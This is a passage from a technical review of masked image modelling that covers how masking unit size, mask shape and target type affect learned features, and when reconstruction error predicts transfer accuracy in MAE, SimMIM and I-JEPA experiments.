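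The accuracies in the table span one percentage point. Each has a sampling error of about 0.17 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so most neighbouring cells are too close to rank. But the three smallest units are in the same order at every ratio, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Xie and colleagues also show one image reconstructed with each of the five mask units at a 60% masking ratio. Small units reproduce the details much better, although the features transfer worse. They argue that nearby pixels and textures are enough to solve the task when the masked regions are small.

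To put unit size and masking ratio on one scale, they introduced AvgDist, the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one:

$$\text{AvgDist}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H}\ \min_{q\in V}\ \lVert p-q\rVert_2$$

Here $H$ is the set of hidden pixel positions and $V$ the set of visible ones. For a single hidden square surrounded by visible pixels, the sum gives an average of 1.3 pixels for a 4×4 square, 3.2 for 16×16, 5.8 for 32×32 and 11.2 for 64×64. When hidden squares touch, they merge into larger holes and the average rises, so a higher masking ratio can partly make up for a small masking unit.

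Accuracy is highest when AvgDist is roughly between 10 and 20 pixels, on images 192 pixels wide, and is lower on both sides of that range. Xie and colleagues suggest that the network learns too many short-range connections when the distance is small, and that the task becomes too hard when it is large. The same pattern appeared on iNaturalist 2018 (a classification dataset with more than 8,000 species), COCO detection and ADE20K segmentation, where an AvgDist of about 15 pixels worked well.

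AvgDist is a useful guide, but a mask whose AvgDist is inside the band can still do worse than the best one. A 192×192 image contains nine units of 64×64 pixels, and a ratio of about 10% hides one of them. Averaged over the nine positions, AvgDist is about 17 pixels, which is well inside the band, but the accuracy was 0.4 points below the best. AvgDist measures how deep the masked regions are, not how much of the image they cover. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the loss covers only a ninth of the image.

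### Smaller tokens and larger holes

Smaller tokens can improve the features as long as the masked regions don't shrink with them. In *Exploring Long-Sequence Masked Autoencoders*, Hu, Debnath and colleagues (2022) pretrained ViT-Base on 241,690 COCO photographs with 75% of each image masked. They used the same image size and network patch size for all detection and segmentation runs, so only the pretraining differed.

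| Patches in the pretraining image | Masking unit | Unit as a share of image width | COCO box score | ADE20K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 1 patch | 1/14 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| 28×28 | 1 patch | 1/28 | 50.5 | 47.8 |
| 28×28 | 2×2 patches | 1/14 | 51.7 | 50.8 |

Smaller patches did not improve either score when masked individually, even though pretraining took about four times as much compute. Masking them in 2×2 blocks restored each masked region to its original share of the image, and both scores rose. With 4×4 blocks the scores began to fall, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the task being too difficult.

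The size of the patch in pixels mattered little. Images 224, 448 and 672 pixels wide, cut into 28×28 patches of 8, 16 and 24 pixels, all led to a COCO score of 51.7. Using the extra computation to train the ordinary MAE four times longer gave worse results, with signs of overfitting on COCO. Raising the masking ratio also did not work as well as using larger mask units. A ratio of 93.75% on the finer grid, which again left the encoder only 49 patches, gave a COCO score of 50.0, below that of the ordinary MAE.

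The improvement depended on the task. When Hu and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for ImageNet classification with the standard 196 patches, the finer grid made little difference (83.5% against 83.6% with ViT-Base, 85.7% against 85.9% with ViT-Large). With COCO pretraining, it added 0.6 points for both networks. They suspect that long sequences help more with photographs of whole scenes containing many objects.

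Kong and colleagues used the same implementation to vary the size of the masking unit, keeping the network's patch at 8 pixels and hiding 75% of each ImageNet image. The table in the CVPR version gives linear-probe accuracies of 62.6%, 69.0% and 73.3% for units of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, but they write in the text that accuracy rises from 8 to 16 and then decreases significantly at 32.

Another set of runs, in the paper's appendix, probably explains the contradiction. These runs use the original MAE design, in which the network's patch grows together with the masking unit. Their accuracies are 62.6%, 67.4% and 55.5%, which fits the sentence in the main text. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of patch size from the effect of masking unit size, which are usually mixed.

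| Masking unit | Network's patch | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 8 pixels | 62.6% |
| 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 67.4% |
| 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 69.0% |
| 32 pixels | 32 pixels | 55.5% |
| 32 pixels | 8 pixels | 73.3% |

With small tokens, larger holes gave steadily better features. With 32-pixel holes, replacing small tokens with large ones lowered the score by almost 18 points. A 224-pixel image has 49 patches of 32 pixels, and at 75% masking the encoder receives 12 of them. Some of the gap may come from the test, because an encoder with 8-pixel patches also processes 784 tokens during probing. Hu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the patch size fixed in the later tasks.

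In the runs with small tokens, accuracy on black-and-white sketches, which lack ordinary texture, also rose with unit size, from 10.7% with 8-pixel units to 18.8% with 16 and 28.3% with 32. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose much less steeply. When Kong and colleagues ran the MAEs on complete images, those trained with larger units preserved the structure of the original better, while those trained with smaller units had lower pixel error. Their latent-variable theory predicts that features get worse again once the units are too large, but none of the units in this series was large enough to show it.

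Masking units of 4×4 patches on a 28×28 grid worked best for Kong and colleagues' linear probe but were already too large for Hu and colleagues' detection and segmentation scores. The two groups used the same grid, masking ratio and network size, but different pretraining images and tests. The best masking unit may well be smaller for detection, because finding an object's edge takes more local detail than classifying the object. Kong and colleagues ran both detection and linear probing on the same encoders only in the design that ties the network's patch size to the masking unit. There, the COCO detection score was 34.2 at 8 pixels, 33.8 at 16 and 32.4 at 32, while the linear probe peaked at 16. This fits the explanation that detection needs more local detail, but they suspect that the 8-pixel detector did better because memory limits forced them to train it with a smaller batch.

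### Why small patches won on CIFAR-10

Bisulco and colleagues trained MAEs on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs over a grid of patch sizes and masking ratios. Smaller patches gave both lower reconstruction error and better linear probes, apparently the reverse of SimMIM's result. Lowering the masking ratio also reduced the error, but the best probes came from small patches with a high ratio. As the patches grew, the ratio that gave the best probes decreased.

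Differences in image size explain much of the disagreement. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a 2×2 patch, which Bisulco and colleagues used in most of their other CIFAR-10 experiments, covers a sixteenth of the width. In a 224-pixel photograph, the equivalent patch would be 14 pixels wide, close to MAE's default, and the equivalent of a 4×4 patch would be 28 pixels wide. In Kong and colleagues' runs with tied sizes, accuracy also fell steeply between 16 and 32 pixels. Those results agree with the CIFAR-10 sweep wherever their ranges overlap.

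The sweep also changes all three sizes together. Smaller patches make the holes shallower, which should hurt, but they also give the network more tokens, which should help. If the extra tokens matter more on such small images, small patches do better overall, and a high masking ratio restores some of the lost distance between hidden and visible pixels. This fits the fall in the best ratio as patches grow, since large patches already put hidden pixels far from visible ones. Confirming this explanation would require varying the masking unit on CIFAR-10 while keeping the network's patch size fixed.

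The features themselves changed in the direction that the distance account predicts. For one predicted pixel at a time, Bisulco and colleagues measured how widely the Jacobian's entries $J_i$ spread over the input, using the entropy

$$S=-\sum_i \frac{|J_i|}{\lVert J\rVert_1}\log\frac{|J_i|}{\lVert J\rVert_1}$$

which is low when a few input pixels dominate. With 60% of the image hidden, larger patches gave higher entropy, so each prediction drew on more of the picture. Changing the masking ratio had a much weaker effect. Larger patches thus pushed the network away from pure smoothing on CIFAR-10 too, even where they made the probe worse, which again suggests that the coarse tokens were to blame.

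### Eight mask shapes at the same budget

Shape can matter even when the ratio and the patch stay fixed. The most systematic comparison is by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, who ran 151 pretraining runs on images and video. (This is Peng Xie, not the Zhenda Xie of SimMIM.)

Most of their image runs use I-JEPA, a method that predicts features instead of pixels. Its *context encoder* processes the visible patches, and a small network called the predictor uses the result to predict feature vectors for the hidden ones. The correct vectors come from a *target encoder*, which processes the whole image. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the context encoder's weights, so the targets change as the context encoder learns. The original I-JEPA experiments had shown that the method is very sensitive to the mask. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, it reached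 54.2% accuracy after pretraining with four large target blocks and 17.6% with random patches.

Xie and Alanwar trained a small ViT on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for 300 epochs. Every mask divided the 14×14 grid into 92 target patches, 76 visible patches, and 28 patches that were neither. They compared randomly scattered patches, patches spread as far apart as possible, horizontal strips one patch tall, twelve small blocks, four blocks, two blocks, one block, and whole quadrants of the image.

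Before training anything, they measured how well each hidden region can be predicted from nearby pixels. They filled the holes with three classical inpainting algorithms, which use general assumptions about images and no learned knowledge of objects. One spreads colours smoothly inward from the edge of the hole. Another, total-variation inpainting, favours flat areas with sharp boundaries, and the last fills the hole so that the image can be built from few wavelet patterns. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. On 5,000 images, the ranking of mask shapes was almost the same for all three algorithms.

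They also derived a score, $\nu$, that depends on the mask alone. Suppose $\psi$ is a pattern that is zero outside the hidden area, and let $P_C$ keep only the visible pixels of an image $x$. Then

$$P_C(x+c\,\psi)=P_C\,x\quad\text{for every number } c$$

so the visible pixels carry no direct information about how much of the pattern the true image contains. A pattern that fills a square of side $s$ can hide in this way only if the hole is large enough to contain the square. Area and contiguity don't matter by themselves. In 512 photographs, most of the variation lay in coarse patterns of 32 to 128 pixels, so the score counts windows of those sizes:

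$$\nu=\sum_{s\in\{32,64,128\}}w_s\,\frac{H_s}{N_s}$$

$N_s$ is the number of $s\times s$ windows that touch a target patch, and $H_s$ is the number of those windows that contain no visible patch. The weights 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46 reflect how much variation photographs have at each size. If every one of these windows contains a visible patch, $\nu$ is 0. For MAE's random masks, $\nu$ is 0.015 at a 50% ratio, 0.078 at 75% and 0.212 at 90%.

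The table gives the score, the total-variation result and the linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100. Xie and Alanwar computed the inpainting column on masks from I-JEPA's sampler, which differ slightly from the training masks. For the runs in the last column, they replaced the feature target with normalized pixels and used MAE's optimizer settings.

| Shape of the hidden region | $\nu$ | Inpainting | Feature target | Pixel target |
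|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips one patch tall | 0.02 | 17.0 dB | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Single patches, spread apart | 0.02 | 17.7 dB | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| Single patches, random | 0.03 | 17.2 dB | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve blocks | 0.10 | 15.7 dB | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 13.8 dB | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 13.8 dB | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| Quadrants | 0.31 | 13.1 dB | 57.0% | 55.5% |
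| One block | 0.35 | 13.4 dB | 62.9% | 58.3% |

Strips are contiguous and cover the same area as the blocks, but every pixel in a strip 16 pixels tall is within eight pixels of its edge. Inpainting recovers strips about as well as scattered patches. With feature targets, strips led to features as poor as those from scattered patches, 24 points behind four blocks. Blocks therefore don't work simply because they are large or connected.

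The features also lost pixel detail as they gained class information. Xie and Alanwar trained a linear readout from each frozen patch vector to a shrunken copy of that patch. Across the eight shapes, readout quality fell as $\nu$ rose (rank correlation −0.91), while the classification probe score improved (0.71). In checkpoints from the same runs, the probe score with random masks rose by only two points between epochs 100 and 300, and the pixel readout hardly changed. With four-block masks, the probe score rose by more than five points and the readout lost two decibels. Three hundred epochs is short by MAE's standards, but the networks trained with random masks showed little sign of outgrowing the shortcut.

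Quadrants are an exception, with nearly the highest $\nu$ but middling features. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a second condition, *reachability*, the share of target patches that have at least one visible patch among their eight neighbours. When the targets are too far from any visible patch, the model can only guess. The number of target patches also matters. One block of 40 target patches has about the same $\nu$ as four blocks totalling 92, but it scored 46.6%, compared with 64.3% for the four blocks.

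### Testing the score

A sweep over shapes changes many things at once, so Xie and Alanwar also varied $\nu$ within a single shape. For each image, they drew 16 placements of four blocks and kept the one with the highest or the lowest score. The highest-scoring placements beat the lowest-scoring ones in all five pairs of runs, by 6.5 points on average. Most of that gap was a loss from choosing low-scoring placements, as choosing high-scoring ones gained only 0.4 to 2.5 points over an unselected draw.

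They then built two pools of four-block masks with almost the same AvgDist and the same largest square inside the holes, but different $\nu$ (0.154 and 0.197). Before training, they recorded a prediction that the higher-$\nu$ pool would score three to four points better. The actual gap was 7.4 points (64.1% against 56.7%), after they excluded one lower-$\nu$ run whose features had collapsed. AvgDist therefore doesn't fully describe a mask, as the result for the single 64-pixel unit in SimMIM's sweep also suggested. But the higher-$\nu$ pool also had lower reachability, and $\nu$ and reachability are so tightly linked at this budget that the test can't separate their effects.

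Across the 22 configurations in the full sweep, $\nu$ and AvgDist predicted accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.770 and 0.766, so an engineer would mostly choose the same masks with either measure. The experiments were also limited to one small network and 100 classes, with two runs for most settings. Accuracy for the same configuration could differ by up to four points between two kinds of GPU, so Xie and Alanwar compared image runs only when they used the same kind.

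### Targets that the encoder makes itself

The eight mask shapes differed by up to 7 points with pixel targets and up to 25 with feature targets. Pixel targets gave better features for every shape that inpainting recovers easily, by 10 to 14 points, and worse features for the larger blocks. The shortcut exists with both targets but harms the features far more when the encoder produces the target.

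I-JEPA's objective shows why. Let $x_C$ be the visible patches, $f$ the context encoder and $t$ the target features, and write $R(u)$ for the lowest average squared error with which any function of $u$ can predict $t$. With squared error and the best possible predictor, the loss is $R(f(x_C))$. The encoder cannot add information to the visible patches, so

$$R\big(f(x_C)\big)\ \ge\ R(x_C)$$

The two sides are equal when the features keep everything in the visible patches that helps to predict the average of $t$. If interpolation from neighbouring patches already predicts $t$ as well as possible, the encoder can minimize the loss without representing objects.

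When $t$ consists of pixels, the error that interpolation leaves remains in the loss throughout training, and an encoder can always lower the loss by learning something about content. When the encoder produces $t$, that error can disappear without the encoder learning content. Suppose the encoder has learned only the average colour of each patch. The target encoder, which follows it, then also outputs average colours, which are easy to interpolate under a scattered mask. The loss is low, but the features are poor. If the encoder began to represent ears, its targets would soon contain ears as well. Ears are harder to predict than colours, so learning them could even raise the loss, and the poor features persist.

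Xie and Alanwar tested this by freezing the encoder from a finished four-block run, which scored 61.4% on the linear probe. They then trained new encoders from scratch to predict its features.

| Target encoder | Random patches | Four blocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average of the encoder itself | 42.1% | 61.2% | 19.1 points |
| Frozen | 67.3% | 68.8% | 1.5 points |

The researchers had decided beforehand that a gap of at most 8 points would support their explanation and a gap of at least 15 would count against it. The gap almost disappeared, so random, scattered masks don't prevent a network from learning good features. The encoder trained with random masks had the easier task, with a final loss of 0.116 against 0.161 for block masks, and ended up almost as good as the encoder trained with block masks.

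Features can be interpolated too. In a separate test with frozen DINO features, averaging the features of nearby visible patches predicted the hidden ones under random masks slightly better than a trained network did (cosine similarity 0.679 against 0.668). But to interpolate a frozen encoder's features, a new encoder must first compute them at the visible patches, and if they encode objects, that requires learning about objects. Pixel targets are also frozen, but interpolating them requires only the visible pixels, which may be why the mask still made a difference of 7 points with pixel targets.

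The control is incomplete because the frozen encoder had learned from block masks, so its good features still came indirectly from a good mask. Nobody has yet tried a frozen encoder trained with scattered masks, and Xie and Alanwar expect that part of the difference would return with one. The control also used two runs per setting, so a real gap of several points is possible.

These results don't overturn He and colleagues' finding that random masks beat block masks for MAE. In the pixel-target runs, masking four blocks beat masking random patches by 4.7 points, but 39% of the patches were visible, compared with 25% in MAE. With only 25% visible, randomly masked patches merge into sizeable holes, and large blocks leave much of the image far from any visible patch. MAE's recipe scored 58.5% in this setting, 1.3 points below the best pixel-target shape.

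### Copying across time

In video, the network can also copy from neighbouring frames. Even if a hidden region is too large to fill in by interpolation within its frame, the frame before or after often shows nearly the same thing in the same place. Xie and Alanwar report that VideoMAE and ST-MAE, two extensions of MAE to video, both found that hiding whole frames was the worst mask for pixel targets and attributed this to leakage from neighbouring frames. A *tube* mask blocks this leakage by hiding the same positions in every frame.

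Their own video runs use feature targets and UCF101, a set of human action clips. Each clip has 16 frames, split into 1,568 tokens that each cover 8×8 pixels in two successive frames. The inpainting score now comes from copying the nearest visible frame and filling in whatever remains.

| Hidden region | Inpainting, 50% hidden | Linear probe, 50% hidden | Linear probe, 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
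| Whole frames | 18.9 dB | 33.7% | 31.3% |
| Random tokens | 17.9 dB | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Blocks, placed anew at each time step | 17.5 dB | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Tubes made from four blocks | 17.1 dB | 41.7% | 36.2% |

At 50% masking, the mask shapes rank in exactly the opposite order by feature quality as by inpainting quality. Whole frames were the easiest to restore and led to the worst features, although masking them leaves the largest possible hole within a frame. The deficit of about 6.6 points stayed the same when Xie and Alanwar repeated the probe with the training masks still in place, which suggests that it doesn't come from giving a complete clip to an encoder trained on a few frames.

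At 90% masking, tubes fell behind random tokens. Every mask now hides plenty, and the share of targets three or more tokens away from anything visible limits the features. That share is 0.1% for random tokens and 30.5% for tubes. V-JEPA, the video version of I-JEPA, hides large blocks that run through the whole clip, and it reached 36.0% accuracy in this setting. Accuracy rose to 48.7% when Xie and Alanwar made 100 tokens inside the blocks visible, and fell to 33.7% when they instead hid 100 more tokens outside the blocks. The finding may not carry over to larger networks, since Xie and Alanwar found random tubes better than blocks, but blocks did better in V-JEPA's much larger experiments.

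A time series, such as hourly temperatures, is even more vulnerable to this problem, because it has no second dimension and each reading sits between two close neighbours. The example of the row of grey pixels applies directly. If neighbouring readings correlate as strongly as those pixels and a random half of them are hidden one at a time, the best interpolation leaves an error of about 0.09 of the variance, compared with 0.55 when they are hidden in blocks of 16. With single time steps masked, learning daily cycles or weather fronts therefore does little to reduce a network's error, unless the series is much noisier than this.

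Xie and Alanwar repeated the comparison on spectrograms, pictures of how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time, and tested the features on classifying everyday sounds. The features reached 64.3% with random-token masks and 52.6% with four-block masks, the reverse of the result on images, and $\nu$ did not predict how the masks ranked (rank correlation −0.10). Most of the coarse variation in a spectrogram extends over long stretches of time, so copying along the time axis restores nearly as much under one mask as under another. Inpainting differed by at most 1.4 dB between any two masks. They ran each mask only once and report sound as a case where their explanation fails.

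## When lower reconstruction error goes with better transfer

Random masks gave MAE a lower reconstruction error and better features than block masks. Grid masks lowered the error further but gave worse features than random masks. Whether lower error indicates better features depends largely on what differs between the models being compared: the mask, the decoder, the length of training, the data or the size of the encoder.

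### Three parts of the error

A masked network's squared error has a floor, the variance of the hidden pixels given the visible ones, and the network's shortfall above that floor. The shortfall has two sources. The encoder can discard information that would have helped, and the decoder can fail to use the information that remains. Let $h=f(x_V)$ be the features that the encoder computes from the visible pixels, and $g(h)$ the decoder's prediction. Then

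$$\mathbb E\lVert x_M-g(h)\rVert^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert x_M-\mathbb E[x_M\mid x_V]\rVert^2}_{\text{floor}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert \mathbb E[x_M\mid x_V]-\mathbb E[x_M\mid h]\rVert^2}_{\text{lost by the encoder}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert \mathbb E[x_M\mid h]-g(h)\rVert^2}_{\text{missed by the decoder}}$$

The cross terms vanish because $h$ depends on the image only through $x_V$. The best prediction from $h$ is therefore the average of the best predictions from all visible contents that produce the same $h$.

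Two networks given the same images and the same kind of mask have the same floor, so any difference in their errors is a difference in shortfall. If the masks differ, the floors differ too, as they did in the row of grey pixels when the masking ratio rose. The network with the lower error can then have the larger shortfall, which makes it the worse of the two even at reconstruction.

None of the three terms measures how useful the features are. An encoder that passes the visible pixels on unchanged loses no information, so its second term is zero, and a powerful decoder can then make the third term small, though this is harder for a weak decoder. If the decoder is a single linear layer, as in SimMIM, a low error means that a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs predicts the hidden pixels well. The encoder must then have done most of the predicting, though possibly by interpolation.

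### Different masks and different targets

*Efficient Nonlinear Multiscale Prediction for Unseen Polycrystalline Textures via Self-Supervised Microstructure Pretraining* (Wei and Chen, 2026) gives a clear example of the moving floor. Wei and Chen trained a three-dimensional MAE on 100,000 simulated blocks of metal, each containing about 810 crystal grains. The input records the crystal's orientation at each of 45×45×45 points. They cut each block into 125 cubes and pretrained for 1,400 epochs at masking ratios from 20% to 90%.

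The final reconstruction error rose steadily with the masking ratio. Wei and Chen warn against taking the low error at small ratios as a sign of better features, because those networks had more information to predict from. When they fine-tuned the encoders to predict a block's stiffness along three axes, the one pretrained with 40% masking did best. It explained more than 80% of the variance on each axis, compared with less than 9% for a network without pretraining. In a second task, the encoder supplied the parameters of a fast mechanical model, and 30% masking gave the lowest validation error (2.59%, against 3.84% without pretraining).

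The model trained with 20% masking had the lowest reconstruction error but was not the best on either task. The best masking ratios were near the bottom of the range, though, so choosing the ratio by reconstruction error would have missed them by only a step or two. Light masking may have worked because of the size of the grains. Each cube has the volume of only six or seven grains, so most grains in a hidden cube extend into neighbouring cubes. With light masking, many of those neighbours are visible and show the grain's orientation. As masking increases, more grains lie wholly inside hidden cubes, and their individual orientations become hard or impossible to predict. The overall mix of orientations, which largely determines the stiffness, can still be estimated from the visible cubes.

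Errors on different targets also can't be compared, because they are in different units. In *Delving Deeper into Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2023) pretrained ViT-Base on ImageNet with MAE's masking, training some models to predict pixels and others to predict the features of an already trained network. Features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, led to the best ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning (84.4%, against 82.9% for pixels). Features from CMAE, which combines masked prediction with matching views of an image, led to the best COCO detection score (52.3, against 50.6 for CLIP features and 50.3 for pixels). The two tasks rank the encoders differently, so no single score per encoder could rank them correctly for both.

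### A larger decoder

A larger decoder can lower the third term without improving the encoder. SimMIM replaced the linear prediction head with heavier ones, up to an "inverse Swin-B" about as large as the encoder. The average absolute error fell from 0.3743 to 0.3722, and training took 2.3 times as much compute. The table gives fine-tuned results for the encoders.

| Downstream task | Linear layer | Two-layer network | Inverse Swin-T | Inverse Swin-B |
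|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.2% | 75.0% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| COCO box score | 49.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| ADE20K | 50.0 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.0 |

Neither of the two heaviest heads beat the linear layer on any task. Most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the largest, on ADE20K, comes from encoders that Xie and colleagues had first fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. We can safely conclude only that better reconstruction did not help. Xie and colleagues suggest that much of the added capacity was wasted in the head, which is discarded after pretraining.

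Much the same group later repeated the test with held-out images. In *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling* (2022), Xie, Zhang and colleagues pretrained SwinV2-B, an encoder with 87 million weights, on 20% of ImageNet with three decoders.

| Decoder | Error on training images | Error on held-out images | Fine-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.46 | 0.47 | 84.4% |
| 4 blocks | 0.44 | 0.48 | 84.4% |
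| 8 blocks | 0.41 | 0.50 | 84.5% |

The larger decoders overfitted, reconstructing the training images better and new images worse, but accuracy barely changed. Xie and colleagues speculate that the decoder protects the encoder from the effects of overfitting. Training error and held-out error would have led to opposite decisions about the largest decoder, even though there was no real difference in the features.

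Bisulco and colleagues varied the number of decoder layers in MAEs trained on CIFAR-10. Adding layers kept lowering the reconstruction error, but linear-probe accuracy peaked at two to four layers. With a one-layer decoder, the model reached 95.26% accuracy after fine-tuning, 0.30 points below their best model, and training took much less time. On ImageNet, He and colleagues found that a one-block decoder was too small for good linear-probe accuracy.

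### Longer training, with and without a mask

Longer training does not change the lowest achievable reconstruction error, so a falling error means that the network is predicting better. In MAE, better prediction has usually come with better features, since linear-probe accuracy kept rising late in the long runs on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Bisulco and colleagues conclude from their CIFAR-10 experiments that reconstruction error does not predict accuracy. Their decoder comparison supports that, but error and accuracy improved together within a single run.

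Without masking, an encoder's features can start getting worse early in training while reconstruction error keeps falling. Medina Moreira and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, which receive the whole image and reproduce it, and probed the frozen encoders at several points in training. The convolutional network's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked after epoch 16 and then declined, while its reconstruction error kept falling on both training and held-out images. ViT-Base, trained on the 100-class part of ImageNet, peaked after six epochs at 39.0% top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring. A ViT-Base trained for 100 epochs with 75% of each image hidden reached 68.8%. The convolutional result is an average of five runs, but the ViT result comes from one.

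Ordinary overfitting can't explain the decline, since held-out error was still falling. The decomposition suggests that the networks learned to copy their input. When nothing is masked, the input determines the target, so the lowest possible error is zero, and a network can reach it by copying. Each ViT token has 768 numbers, as many as a patch has pixel values, so the encoder has room to pass everything through. The convolutional encoder's last layer outputs 2,048 numbers for 3,072 pixel values, which leaves only slightly less room. Held-out error can reveal that a network has memorized its training images, but not that it has learned to copy, because copying works on new images too.

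*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the unmasked error can be lower for the wrong network, even with unlimited data. The model generates each sample from two hidden factors, $\lambda$ and $\nu$, each with its own direction in the data. In the main example, $\lambda$ is a standard Gaussian, and $\nu$ is $\sqrt2$ when $\lambda$ is more than about 0.67 away from zero and $-\sqrt2$ otherwise. $\lambda$ completely determines $\nu$, but the two are uncorrelated because $\nu$ depends on the size of $\lambda$, not its sign. A rescaling step removes any extra variance along $\nu$'s direction, so PCA cannot find that direction.

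The autoencoder has one hidden unit with weights $w$ and an activation function $\sigma$. All its reconstructions lie on the line through $w$. The closest point to $x$ on that line is the orthogonal projection, and a linear unit with weights of the right length outputs exactly that. For every $w$ and every $\sigma$, therefore,

$$\Big\lVert x-\frac{w}{\sqrt d}\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w^\top x}{\sqrt d}\Big)\Big\rVert^2\ \ge\ \big\lVert x-(\tilde w^\top x)\,\tilde w\big\rVert^2,\qquad \tilde w=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

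No nonlinear unit can have a lower error than the best linear one, but the linear unit learns only the direction of $\lambda$. It performs at chance when the later task is to classify samples by their position along $\nu$'s direction, while units with suitable nonlinear activations do much better despite their higher held-out error. Lower error can also go with worse classification among nonlinear units. With enough samples, ReLU had a higher held-out error than the similar ELU activation but classified better.

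The inequality holds only because the network has a single hidden unit. In a deep network, nonlinear layers can lower the error as well. Conde Mendes and colleagues use the model to question the common practice of using held-out loss to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as network width.

### More data and a larger encoder

The strongest evidence in favour of reconstruction error comes from the data-scaling paper. Xie and colleagues used SimMIM with one fixed recipe: 32-pixel masking units, 60% of the image hidden, normalized pixels as the target and a linear head. They varied three other things:

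- the encoder, from 49 million to about 1 billion weights;
- the pretraining set, from 10% of ImageNet (128,000 images) to the larger ImageNet-22K (14.2 million);
- the training length, from 125,000 to 500,000 steps of 2,048 images each.

The longest run goes through the smallest dataset about 8,000 times and the largest about 72 times. Every model's held-out error is measured on ImageNet's validation images, so the error floor is the same throughout. The encoders were then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the three smaller sizes also on iNaturalist 2018, COCO and ADE20K. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each error and the fine-tuned score. A value near −1 means lower error goes with better transfer.

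| Downstream task | Training error, overfitted models | Training error, other models | Held-out error, overfitted models | Held-out error, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.26 | −0.64 | −0.79 | −0.90 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | +0.17 | −0.46 | −0.54 | −0.78 |
| COCO detection | +0.54 | −0.35 | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| COCO segmentation | +0.62 | −0.31 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| ADE20K | +0.75 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.90 |

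Lower held-out reconstruction error goes with better transfer in all ten cases, and the correlation is strong in most. Training error predicts transfer much less well, and among overfitted models, lower training error goes with worse transfer.

Memorization accounts for the reversal. After the longest run on 10% of ImageNet, SwinV2-L (195 million weights) had a reconstruction error of 0.351 on training images and 0.515 on held-out ones. In one training photograph, it filled in black hair on a dog whose visible parts were all white. Training four times as long on this subset lowered the model's ADE20K score from 43.4 to 41.9, while the same change on all of ImageNet raised it from 48.0 to 51.1.

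Held-out error also tracked accuracy when the best encoder size changed with the amount of data. Larger encoders always had lower training error, but they had lower held-out error only when they didn't overfit. With 20% of ImageNet, the 655-million-weight SwinV2-H reached at most 84.4% accuracy, slightly below the smaller SwinV2-L at 84.7%. With all of ImageNet, SwinV2-H reached 86.3% and SwinV2-L 85.9%.

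Encoder size alone could produce the correlation if larger encoders predict pixels better and also classify better for unrelated reasons, but the earlier SimMIM results make this less likely on ImageNet. When Xie and colleagues trained Swin encoders with 88, 197 and 658 million weights on labels alone, accuracy stayed flat at 83.3%, 83.5% and 83.3%. After masked pretraining, it rose with size, from 84.0% to 85.4% and 85.7%.

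The correlations also have more specific limits, which matter more in practice. The lines that Xie and colleagues fitted to the overfitted models and to the other models have different slopes, so the same held-out error can go with different accuracies in the two groups. All five tests use fine-tuning, which can give good accuracy even with features that do poorly under a linear probe. The recipe also fixes the mask, the target and the linear head, and those are the choices that made error misleading elsewhere. In the same paper, lower error no longer went with better transfer when the three decoders replaced the linear head.

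On CIFAR-10, Bisulco and colleagues found that adding encoder layers lowered the reconstruction error and kept raising linear-probe accuracy. Networks trained only on the labels levelled off at 83–84% accuracy, and one with 20 layers did worse than one with 12.

Once the dataset is large enough, adding images changes both reconstruction error and transfer accuracy little. In the runs by Xie and colleagues that did not overfit, reconstruction error was similar across dataset sizes. Lu and colleagues tested up to 100 million web images, with CLIP features as the target. ViT-Large's fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.2% with 0.5 million images to 86.1% with 5 million, but only to 86.2% with 100 million. They conclude that more images stop helping at about 10 million on most tasks, except for detecting rare object types.

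That plateau may partly reflect the length of training. Lu and colleagues went through the 5 million images 300 times and the 100 million 15 times, so both runs had 1.5 billion image views. In the data-scaling experiments, large encoders gained from more data only when they also trained for longer.

### Judging features without labels

Fine-tuning every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so Xie and colleagues recommend held-out error as a substitute. Held-out error can compare encoders that share a mask, a target and a decoder, but it can't choose the mask. AvgDist can roughly guide that choice before any training because it depends only on the mask. For the same reason, it gives encoders trained with the same mask the same score.

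Other label-free measures look at the features. RankMe, a measure designed for self-supervised image encoders, estimates how many directions the features use. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ be the singular values of a matrix that holds one image's features in each row. Then

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l\sigma_l}$$

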